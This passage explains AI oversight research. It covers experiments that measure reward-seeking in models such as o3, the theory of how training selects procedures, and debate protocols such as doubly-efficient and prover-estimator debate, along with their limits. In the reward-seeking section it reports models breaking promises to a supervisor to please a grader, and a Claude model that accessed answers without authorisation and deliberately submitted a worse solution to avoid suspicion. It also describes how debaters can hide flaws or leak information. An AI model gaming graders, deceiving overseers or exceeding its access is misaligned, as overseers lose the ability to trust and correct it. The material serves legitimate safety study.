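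In reinforcement learning, a *grader* scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards changes its behaviour. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that cares about the developers' wishes behave identically. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two by giving models false beliefs.

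One copy of a model was trained on synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. Each set had about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users. The measure is how much more often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it than when users do.

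The two parties must be in conflict. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also flawed, because models sometimes recognise this as a test.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned that way.

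They then examined four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model favoured the grader more over users, leadership and European law at later stages. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little.

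Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. In one condition, the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, they swapped the two preferences.

| Stage of training | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty |
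|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late stage. In both conditions, the late model mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, against its developers' stated wishes. Its 87% rate was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so it was already behaving much as if the grader rewarded finishing. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

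Learning to cheat on tests strengthened the effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat shifted by 86. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

These results are the best evidence so far that training can produce something like the human simulator, since an honest reporter's answers wouldn't depend on what the grader likes. They don't show why a model follows the grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or satisfy graders to protect some other aim, and the measure cannot distinguish these motives. There are also proofs that behaviour alone cannot identify a system's aims. The o3 results are also not from a released product.

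The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on one model, but it is a reason not to assume that every such training run produces the effect.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. They also cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An overseer who saw only the solution would have had no reason to object.

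### Which procedure training selects

If an honest reporter and a human simulator score equally well, something other than the score must determine which one training produces. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* separates two influences: how much a pattern of thought causes behaviour that training reinforces, and how likely the pattern was to begin with.

A simplified calculation shows how they interact. Suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each procedure by its average score, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. If both procedures always score 1, their shares stay at their starting values. If the overseer's recorded answer is wrong on 1% of training questions, the honest reporter scores 0.99 and the simulator still scores 1. A simulator that starts with a share of one in 1,000 then overtakes the honest reporter after about 690 rounds.

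The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea, borrowed from population genetics, to real training. It predicts how a behaviour will spread from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favours it. For the reward R itself, the equation is

dR/dt = κησ,

where κη is a constant for the training recipe and σ measures how much the scores vary between attempts at the same task. When every attempt scores the same, σ is zero and learning stops, as in the tie between the two procedures. With the constant fitted on a single run, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

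Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, points to task variety as one possible pressure, on the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the tasks are varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

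Suppose training consists of 100,000 attempts, spread evenly across different kinds of task. A habit that suits only one kind has 10,000 chances to earn a reward if there are ten kinds, but only 100 if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader wants can earn a reward in all 100,000 attempts either way. Varied training therefore creates a pressure towards reward-seeking, though this example doesn't show how often reward-seeking wins. The pressure is relevant to J because its training has to cover every kind of question that users ask.

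## Debate as a way to judge what the overseer cannot work out alone

In the vault example, the human simulator answers "yes" on night 10,001 and nobody contradicts it. Debate adds a second AI system, which earns a reward for pointing out the screen. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a zero-sum game between two systems, Alice and Bob. Both see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

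Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday, and Alice answers "Alaska." The judge can't tell whether a better answer exists. Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of argument on which Alice and Bob still disagree, not a full comparison of Alaska and Bali. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska.

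The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Whether that is true depends on the judge, the question and the two debaters' abilities, and most later work on debate has been about those abilities.

### How debate resembles J = R[J]

Irving and colleagues compare debate with iterated amplification but don't discuss J = R[J], so the comparison here is an interpretation, not their result. An overseer who uses J to analyse a chess position asks about every legal move. In a debate, Alice splits a claim into sub-claims, Bob disputes one, and Alice splits that one in turn. They repeat this until a person can judge what is left. Because the number of rounds is limited, the questions are well-founded and no answer can be justified only by a copy of itself.

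The overseer with J gets a reply to every sub-question, whereas the judge of a debate checks only one claim, at the end of one chain. The judge has to infer that the other sub-claims are true because Bob didn't dispute them. This inference is good only if Bob would have found any that were false.

### Why unlimited debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE

To find the theoretical limit of debate, Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time program and give the debaters unlimited computing power. Working alone, the judge can solve the problems in P. If Alice can give the judge one piece of evidence, the judge can also settle problems in NP. If Bob can reply, Alice needs evidence that no possible reply can defeat. Each further statement adds another level of reply, and with a polynomial number of statements the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE.

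A small game shows why one line of play is enough. Alice moves, Bob replies and Alice moves again, each time choosing left or right. Alice claims she can force a win.

| Alice's first move | Bob's reply | If Alice then plays left | If Alice then plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| Left | Right | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| Right | Left | Alice wins | Alice wins |
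| Right | Right | Bob wins | Bob wins |

The claim is true because Alice can win by opening with left and then playing the opposite of Bob's reply. If Bob won both games in the top row, the claim would be false, because he could win by answering left with left and right with right. When both sides play perfectly, the winner of a single game shows whether the claim is true, so the judge can watch one game and doesn't need the table. A game with 100 such moves can unfold in about 10³⁰ ways, but the judge still watches only 100 moves.

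Any computation with limited memory can be turned into a short game like this. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a computation with 2³⁰ steps, or about a billion. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. If Alice's result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, so Bob can always choose a half with a mistake in it. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after 30 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

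In the earlier example of counting primes, random checks had a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the mistake. If Bob can count primes correctly, he chooses the half that contains the mistake every time and reaches it in 13 rounds.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since nobody expects trained models to solve all of PSPACE. They also ran a small test with images of handwritten digits, in which a judging program received only six pixels of each image. It recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. When an honest program and a lying program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won for 88.9% of the images if the lying program had to name a false digit in advance, and for 74.4% if it did not. Both programs chose pixels by searching through thousands of possible continuations with full access to the judge, which is easy with six pixels but not with long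 arguments.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the PSPACE result, Bob needs unlimited computing power to know which half contains the mistake. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that when people without such power debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

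Their simplest illustration uses prime numbers. Suppose N is a 600-digit product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that N is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer.

Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob knows this but can't tell which one, so he guesses, with a 1 in 10 chance of being right. Alice then divides the range he picked into ten again, and after about 300 rounds the debate reaches a single number. The chance that Bob has guessed correctly every time is about one in 10³⁰⁰. If he has guessed wrong even once, Alice's last claim, that a particular number doesn't divide N, is true. The judge does the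 division and declares Alice the winner.

If the judge instead accepted Bob's statement that there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long proof by making the same statement about it. Almost every step in an obfuscated argument is right, so a judge who checks only a few steps can't distinguish it from a sound one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime example would cause trouble in practice, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. They worried more about the physics debates because, as far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater argues that it supports the answer,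 then repeats the process with other sub-claims. If the answer is wrong, about five out of ten such sub-claims will be false, and a few false assumptions are enough to support almost anything.

Honest arguments about the same questions looked similar. Two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater on a single step, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

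They concluded that if debaters have only polynomial computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can toss coins. Computer scientists believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE. They thought iterated amplification might have the same limitation. J does not have this limitation, because by assumption J knows which range contains a factor. A perfect predictor of J would have to be able to factor N, but a trained one may be no better at factoring than Bob.

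### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument. They represent human judgment with an oracle that answers single small questions, and give the debaters and the judge only black-box access to it. The basic version works as follows:

1. Alice carries out agreed instructions and records every step, including a prediction of what a person would answer to each small question.
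2. Bob points to one step that Alice supposedly got wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right.

An honest Bob can find a mistake by following the same instructions and comparing the two records. If the work takes T steps, an honest debater needs about T log T steps and always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The trick with the ranges no longer works, because Alice would have to write out about 10³⁰⁰ divisions.

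People can answer the same question differently, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose the debate is about whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study, claiming its methods are flawed. She has to predict the share of people who would agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

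This version needs an extra assumption, because many small errors in the probabilities could add up to a large one. It assumes that if every probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer is off by at most Kδ, where K is a fixed number. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K² but doesn't otherwise depend on the length of the work. When a conclusion needs all T steps to be right, K can be as large as T, and the method saves nothing. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million human answers about the disputed step, though better constants are probably possible.

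In ordinary complexity theory, a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. This theorem fails when the computation includes answers from a black-box oracle, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use two competing debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to a single prover and extends such efficient proofs to computations that use an oracle.

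The main limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that somebody has to write down an argument that a person could check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an AI system may have learned shortcuts that no person can follow. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full argument has a million steps. Alice would have to write only 2,000 steps if she wrote the 1,000 short ones, let Bob pick one, and explained only that one. But if she fills the short steps with claims that neither debater can verify, Bob doesn't know which one to pick, and the obfuscated arguments problem returns.

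The post suggests letting Bob test Alice on a related problem to which Bob secretly knows the answer. In the example about prime factors, Bob could multiply two primes he knows and ask Alice which range contains a factor of the product. If Alice can't tell, there is no reason to trust Alice's claims about the ranges for N. This test works only in some cases.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims, but Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is. Alice then chooses one sub-claim to pursue and can bet that Bob's probability for it is too low or too high. Bob's estimates in the next round settle the bet, except in the last round, when a human judgment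 settles it. Alice gains or loses in proportion to Bob's error.

In the prime example, Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but there is no chance that all ten are, which fits Bob's view that N is not prime. Assume for simplicity that the judge can check a whole range directly. If Alice picks a range at random and bets that 90% is too low, Alice gains 0.1 when the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Betting that 90% is too high also gives an average of zero. Alice could profit on average only by knowing where the factor is.

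The same tactic can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 sub-claims, and Alice knows that all of them are true. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 99% chance of being true. He has denied the conclusion outright but is off by only 0.01 on each sub-claim, so Alice can win almost nothing by betting.

Honest provers therefore need arguments that don't depend on every detail. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong when each sub-answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all 100 of its sub-answers to be right, ρ is 100.

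Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of judging a drug by whether most studies support it. Suppose 60 of 90 studies do. To remove the majority, somebody has to overturn 15 of the 60. If they choose the 15 at random, each supporting study has a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, and the majority always disappears. No other way of choosing is more likely to remove the majority for the same risk to each study, so ρ is 4. The lowest ρ for which an argument is stable is its *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure of how easily a few wrong sub-answers can overturn a conclusion.

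The possible reward grows by a factor of ρ in each round, so when Bob gives an honest estimate or the human judge steps in, an honest Alice wins back more than all her earlier losses. With d levels of splitting, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim expects to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff at or only slightly above this minimum times the share of questions she answers correctly. If ρ is 4 and d is 5, the minimum is 1/4,096, so training would have to detect a very small difference in payoff.

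Bob's strategy may use Alice's abilities and needs more computation than Alice's. The bound on the extra work grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each split. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The proof builds Bob's strategy with a procedure that nobody can run, because it requires the right answers. The proof therefore shows that a good strategy exists, but training would still have to find it.

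The guarantee is also weaker than the one for doubly-efficient debate, where honest debaters have a strategy that works against every opponent. Here, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. The theorem describes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it as well as possible. The guarantee also holds only on average. Alice ends up answering almost all questions correctly, but she could still get a particular one wrong, such as whether to delete a hospital's records. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems.

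If Alice knows that a claim is true but has only unstable arguments for it, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. A judge could already avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The original difficulty was accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and Barnes did not think the protocol solved the original examples. Stable arguments do exist when enough independent evidence supports a claim, but nobody knows how many important questions have such evidence. A mathematical proof usually isn't a stable argument, because one wrong step invalidates the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such proofs in Lean and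 using debate for less exact claims.

Their first version also defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. The definition above comes from the July 2026 revision, which fixed it.

| Protocol | Judge | Debaters | Condition on the argument | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Polynomial time | Both unlimited | Polynomial number of statements | Perfect play gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE |
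| Doubly-efficient debate | Checks one step, with a fixed number of human answers | Honest one needs about T log T steps; dishonest one may be unlimited | A person could check all T steps; small errors don't add up | Honest debater always wins if human answers are fixed, or at least 60% of the time if they vary (repetition raises this) |
| Prover-estimator debate | One human judgment at the end | Honest Alice can answer every sub-claim; honest Bob needs more computation than Alice | Stable, or an honest Alice may lose | Right on almost all questions, on average, if Alice commits first and Bob responds well |

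### What else the judge learns

All of these guarantees concern the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) showed that a debater can help the judge reach the right verdict and still choose what else the judge learns. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and several sets of true evidence would each prove that it is. A debater who wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can present the set that points that way, although nobody asked about the cause.

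Holland and colleagues analysed this mathematically for the probabilistic version of doubly-efficient debate. Because human answers vary, the rules must allow small inaccuracies in what Alice reports, and she can use this freedom to convey information unrelated to the question. Each report conveys very little of it, but the total grows with the number of rounds, while Alice's chance of winning hardly changes. An honest Bob has no grounds to object, because each report is accurate enough.

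Their partial remedy lets Bob challenge a pattern of reports as well as a single one. If Alice's recent reports have all leaned slightly in the same direction, Bob can challenge them together, and Alice loses if the judge confirms the lean. Looking back over more rounds reveals smaller leans but gives the judge more to check. Holland and colleagues proved that the remedy works against the kind of consistent lean they studied, but not that it stops a debate from revealing other information. A debater who chose which true evidence to present about the bridge's maintenance could still report every probability accurately, and Bob would find no lean to challenge.

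## How many human judgments oversight must use

Every challenge in a debate takes some of the judge's time, and human time is likely to be the most expensive part of any oversight scheme. Two results from 2026 quantify the human work required. *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, showed that a judge can settle an argument with about a million parts by reading 23 bits. Li and colleagues proved that checking an argument of the same size can take almost a million questions to a human. Both proofs are sound, and the results are compatible because they count work done by different people.

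### What the judge has to read

*Debate query complexity* is the smallest number of bits a judge must read to settle a debate correctly. The debate is about the value of a function f, which maps n input bits to 0 or 1. Two debaters with unlimited computing power see the input and take turns writing a transcript of any length. The judge reads bits from the input or the transcript, and can choose each one based on the bits already read. The debater defending the right answer must be able to win against every opponent.

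Suppose a circuit computes f using gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Debaters can debate the result by walking back through the circuit from the final gate, taking turns choosing which input to follow, until they reach a single input bit. The judge reads the whole path and that bit, so the number of bits read is the depth of the circuit plus one.

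Cross-examination is much cheaper when the circuit is deep:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs, and decides whether Alice got that gate right.

In a circuit with s gates, the gate's number takes log₂(s) bits and the gate itself takes three more, so the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits. For 2²⁰ gates (about a million), that is 23 bits. If the circuit is 1,000 gates deep, walking back through it would take 1,001 bits. When Alice's final output is wrong, there is always a wrong gate for Bob to point to, because a circuit with every gate right gives the right output.

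The same method applies to the judge's own reasoning. In an ordinary debate about a PSPACE problem, the judge reads the whole transcript and then does a polynomial-time calculation. Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point to a faulty step. If the calculation uses n^c gates, the judge reads only c·log₂(n) + 3 bits.

This covers every problem in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE where the judge also gets a fixed advice string of polynomial length for each input length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the converse. A judge who reads a·log₂(n) bits can only look at about n^a different places across all possible debates. The debaters can leave out any round the judge would never look at, and a table of polynomial size can list everything the judge might do. With that table as the advice, the problem is in PSPACE/poly. The functions that a judge can settle by reading O(log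 n) bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly.

The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must read at least log₂(n) of them, and a judge who may toss coins and be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂(n) − 3. For an input of a million bits, the first minimum is about 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries are enough for such an input regardless of the problem's complexity. That is a little too optimistic, because their formula gives 63 if the judge's calculation takes n³ gates, although 63 is still very small.

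It will be hard to show that ordinary problems need many more bits than the minimum. A proof that a problem in NP needs log₂(n) + 6 bits would imply that every circuit for that problem has at least 8n gates. The best known lower bound for an explicit problem in NP is about 5n gates, and mathematicians have been trying to improve such bounds for decades.

This model does not represent people. Every bit counts equally, whether it records a gate's output or a lawyer's opinion, and the debaters already know everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and questions about human values among their open problems.

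### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues study debates in which the debaters have limited computing power and a black box answers questions on the human's behalf. One debater, Alice, defends a claim by splitting it into q sub-claims and stating whether each is true. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, turns her q answers into a verdict.

A set of sub-claims is a *sensitive block* if changing Alice's answers to all of them would change the verdict. Fractional block sensitivity, the ρ of prover-estimator debate, measures how thinly a liar can spread the false answers. It is the solution of a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that involves only weighted sums. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B of zero or more, and the aim is to make the total weight as large as possible:

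ρ = max Σ w_B, where for every sub-claim, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1.

Dividing these weights by ρ turns them into probabilities. A liar who chooses a block with these probabilities always changes the verdict, but each sub-claim has at most a 1/ρ chance of being in the block.

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, and here the two have the same solution. The dual gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i of zero or more, and the aim is to make the total as small as possible:

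ρ = min Σ t_i, where the weights within every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

We can treat this as an inspection plan in which Bob checks sub-claim i with probability t_i/ρ. He then has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false answer, whichever answers the liar falsified.

For example, suppose a claim depends on 99 published studies and is true if at least 50 of them support it. Alice states that 66 do. The verdict is wrong only if at least 17 of those 66 do not support the claim, since 66 − 17 = 49. Bob can give each of the 66 studies a weight of 1/17 and the rest a weight of zero. Every sensitive block then has a weight of at least 1, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Equal weights on all sets of 17 of these 66 studies give the same total in the other program, so ρ is exactly 66/17.

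If Alice states that only 50 studies support the claim, a single mistake changes the verdict, so Bob has to treat all 50 alike and ρ is 50. If all 99 sub-claims must be true, ρ is 99.

| Rule | Alice's answers | Mistakes needed to change the verdict | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | All 99 true | 50 | 1.98 | 8 |
| Majority | 66 true | 17 | 3.9 (about 4) | 59 (64 if ρ is 4) |
| Majority | 50 true | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
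| All must be true | All 99 true | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

The last column gives approximately how many questions a debate with three levels of splitting must ask. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom, and when everything must be true, the debate has to ask about as many. With a two-thirds majority at every level, it needs about one question for every 15,000 in the tree.

The measure depends on Alice's answers as well as the rule. If she says that not all 99 sub-claims are true, she only has to name a false one. Bob then knows which sub-claim to check, and ρ is 1.

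### The protocol and why it works

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule, the number of rounds d and a limit on ρ. Alice answers the main question, and each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current question into q sub-questions and answers all of them. If the rule does not turn these answers into the one she is defending, she loses immediately.
2. Bob solves the dual program to find ρ for this step. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
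3. Bob picks a sub-question at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights t_i. The next round is about that sub-question.

After d rounds, a person answers the question that is left. Alice wins if her answer is the same.

Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on its parts. He doesn't have to know which of Alice's answers are wrong, as he did in the original debate.

To see why this works, suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer and passes both checks. Let B be the set of sub-questions she has answered wrongly. Changing her answers on B would make all her answers correct, and the rule would then give the correct verdict instead of the one she is defending. B is therefore a sensitive block. The weights in B add up to at least 1 and all the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a question from B with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice has to defend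 a wrong answer in the next round, and the same argument applies. Alice therefore loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, either by failing a check or by still defending a wrong answer when a person answers the last question.

With a limit of 4 and three rounds, this probability is at least 1/64. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss exposes a liar. The judge can repeat the debate as needed, and the chance of catching a false claim is at least 63% after 64 debates and at least 99% after 293. Each debate uses one human answer. An honest Alice must answer 99 sub-questions in each of the three rounds, or 297 of the 980,199 in the whole tree.

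Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one covers every individual question, including whether to delete a hospital's records.

As in prover-estimator debate, Alice loses if she is right but has only a sensitive argument. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural because, if every step relies on a somewhat fuzzy human judgment, people should be suspicious of a conclusion that one misjudgment would overturn. That is reasonable for a review of 99 studies, where Alice can look for more evidence. This reasoning is less helpful for a contract of several thousand pages, which is safe to sign only if none of its clauses is harmful. If Alice believes the contract is safe, she can make that claim less sensitive only by finding a reason that covers many clauses at once.

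### Why no checker can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. They made the checker's job as easy as they could by treating the judge and an honest Bob as one checker who sees the whole tree of sub-questions from the start and can exchange any messages with Alice. They counted only m, the number of questions the checker asks the human.

The proof compares two possible humans. The first human's answers make the main claim true. To construct the second, Li and colleagues look at how the checker divides its questions among the parts of the tree. For any division, the first linear program guarantees that some sensitive block of sub-claims gets at most 1/ρ of the questions. The same is true one level down, within each sub-claim in that block, and so on. After d levels, this gives a set of bottom questions that makes up at most 1/ρ^d of what the checker asks. The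 second human gives the opposite answers to those questions, which makes the main claim false, and agrees with the first about everything else.

A checker that never asks one of those questions cannot tell the two humans apart. The chance that it asks one is at most m/ρ^d, so its probability of accepting the claim can differ by no more than that between the two cases. But a checker that is wrong with probability at most ε must accept with probability at least 1 − ε in the first case and at most ε in the second. It follows that

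m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

With an error rate of 1% and three levels, a checker needs at least 58 human answers when 66 of 99 sub-claims hold at each level, and at least 122,500 when 50 hold. If all 99 must hold, it needs at least about 951,000.

The bound has three important assumptions:

- **The human is a black box.** The checker learns about the human's judgment only by asking, and the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another.
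- **The bottom questions are all different.** If all 99 sub-claims came down to the same question, a single answer would settle them.
- **The decomposition is fixed.** The bound applies to a particular way of splitting the claim. Another argument for the same claim may have a much lower ρ.

Because of the last assumption, even if one argument takes many human judgments to check, that doesn't show that the claim itself does. Someone without enough judgments to check a 50-to-49 majority might find a second, independent body of evidence that gives a clearer answer.

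### Twenty-three bits or a million questions

The case where all 99 sub-claims must be true shows how the two results fit together. With three levels, the main claim is true only if all 970,299 bottom claims are true. A circuit can combine that many bits with 970,298 AND gates, slightly fewer than 2²⁰. With cross-examination, the judge therefore reads at most 23 bits, at most two of which are human judgments about bottom claims. Li and colleagues' bound for the same tree is about 951,000 questions.

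In cross-examination, Bob already knows which bottom claim is false, because he has unlimited computing power and can see every input bit. Here, seeing every input bit means knowing how the human would answer all 970,299 questions. He needs the 23 bits only to tell the judge what he knows. In Li and colleagues' model, Bob has to find the false claim by asking, and his questions count towards the total. If one claim out of 970,299 is false and nothing distinguishes it from the rest, he has to ask about nearly all of them.

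Doubly-efficient debate falls between the two, because Bob predicts the human's answers and the judge asks the human for only one. Li and colleagues note that their debates could also use this method to need only one human answer, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree, which is usually infeasible.

| Approach | How Bob finds the false claim | What counts as cost | Cost for 970,299 claims that must all be true |
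|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | He already knows | Bits the judge reads | 23 bits |
| Doubly-efficient debate | He predicts the human's answer to every claim | Questions the judge asks | 1 question, plus about a million steps of computing |
| Li and colleagues' lower bound | He has to ask | Questions the judge or Bob asks | About 951,000 questions |

Whether oversight can use few human judgments therefore depends largely on whether Bob can predict people. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* states explicitly that when the debaters consult the human-judgment oracle, they are predicting what a person would say, and that only the judge's own questions use human time. In the contract example, if Bob can recognise harmful clauses as well as a lawyer does, he can read all the pages himself and show the judge a single clause. If he had Christiano's perfect predictor, he would know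 every human answer without asking anyone.

A trained predictor makes mistakes, and even rare ones matter in a tree this large. Suppose Bob mispredicts the human on 0.01% of the bottom claims, and Alice is wrong about only one of them. Bob then disagrees with her on 98 claims, and 97 of those disagreements are his own errors. If he may challenge only one claim and can't tell which is Alice's error, he has about a 1% chance of picking it. The judge could ask a person about all 98, which is far fewer than 951,000 but many more than one. And if Bob mispredicts the claim Alice got wrong, he won't disagree with her about it.

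### What it would take to open the black box

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct. Li and colleagues' lower bound therefore concerns how many human judgments it takes to find out what a person thinks, not whether the person is right.

*How to Avoid Debate* shows that random spot checks are enough to oversee a single prover, with no opponent, when the result would stay the same even if any fraction ε of the human answers were wrong. The prover first commits to a complete record of questions and answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that nobody can change the record later. It then proves that the record leads to the claimed result. The checker opens 2/ε random entries and asks a person about each one. If ε is 10%, this takes 20 questions, and a record with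 more than 10% wrong answers passes at most about 12% of the time, however long it is. The method still treats the human as a black box, and it is consistent with Li and colleagues' analysis, since a result this robust has a ρ of at most 1/ε. It doesn't help when every answer must be correct. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can be this efficient for every computation that uses a black box.

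The same paper has a second protocol that needs only one question for any computation of polynomial size, but it requires the human's answers to follow a low-degree polynomial. The idea comes from the classical single-prover proof for PSPACE. Two different polynomials of degree D in one variable agree at no more than D points. So if the prover encodes the record as polynomials and one answer in it is false, the encoding will be wrong at almost every point, and checking one random point will almost certainly reveal the error. With a degree of 100 million and 2¹²⁸ possible points, the chance of missing it is less than one in 10³⁰.

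The difficulty is that the random point is hardly ever a real question. Suppose two facts describe a study: whether it was randomised (u) and whether it was large (v), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A person can judge the four possible kinds of study, giving answers a₀₀, a₀₁, a₁₀ and a₁₁. The simplest polynomial that matches these answers is

P(u, v) = a₀₀(1 − u)(1 − v) + a₀₁(1 − u)v + a₁₀u(1 − v) + a₁₁uv.

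The checker might need the polynomial's value at u = 5 and v = 3, but a person can't judge a study with those values, because a real study is either randomised (1) or not (0). We can calculate the value as 8a₀₀ − 12a₀₁ − 10a₁₀ + 15a₁₁, but only after getting all four human answers. If 20 yes-or-no facts described each study, we would need more than a million answers.

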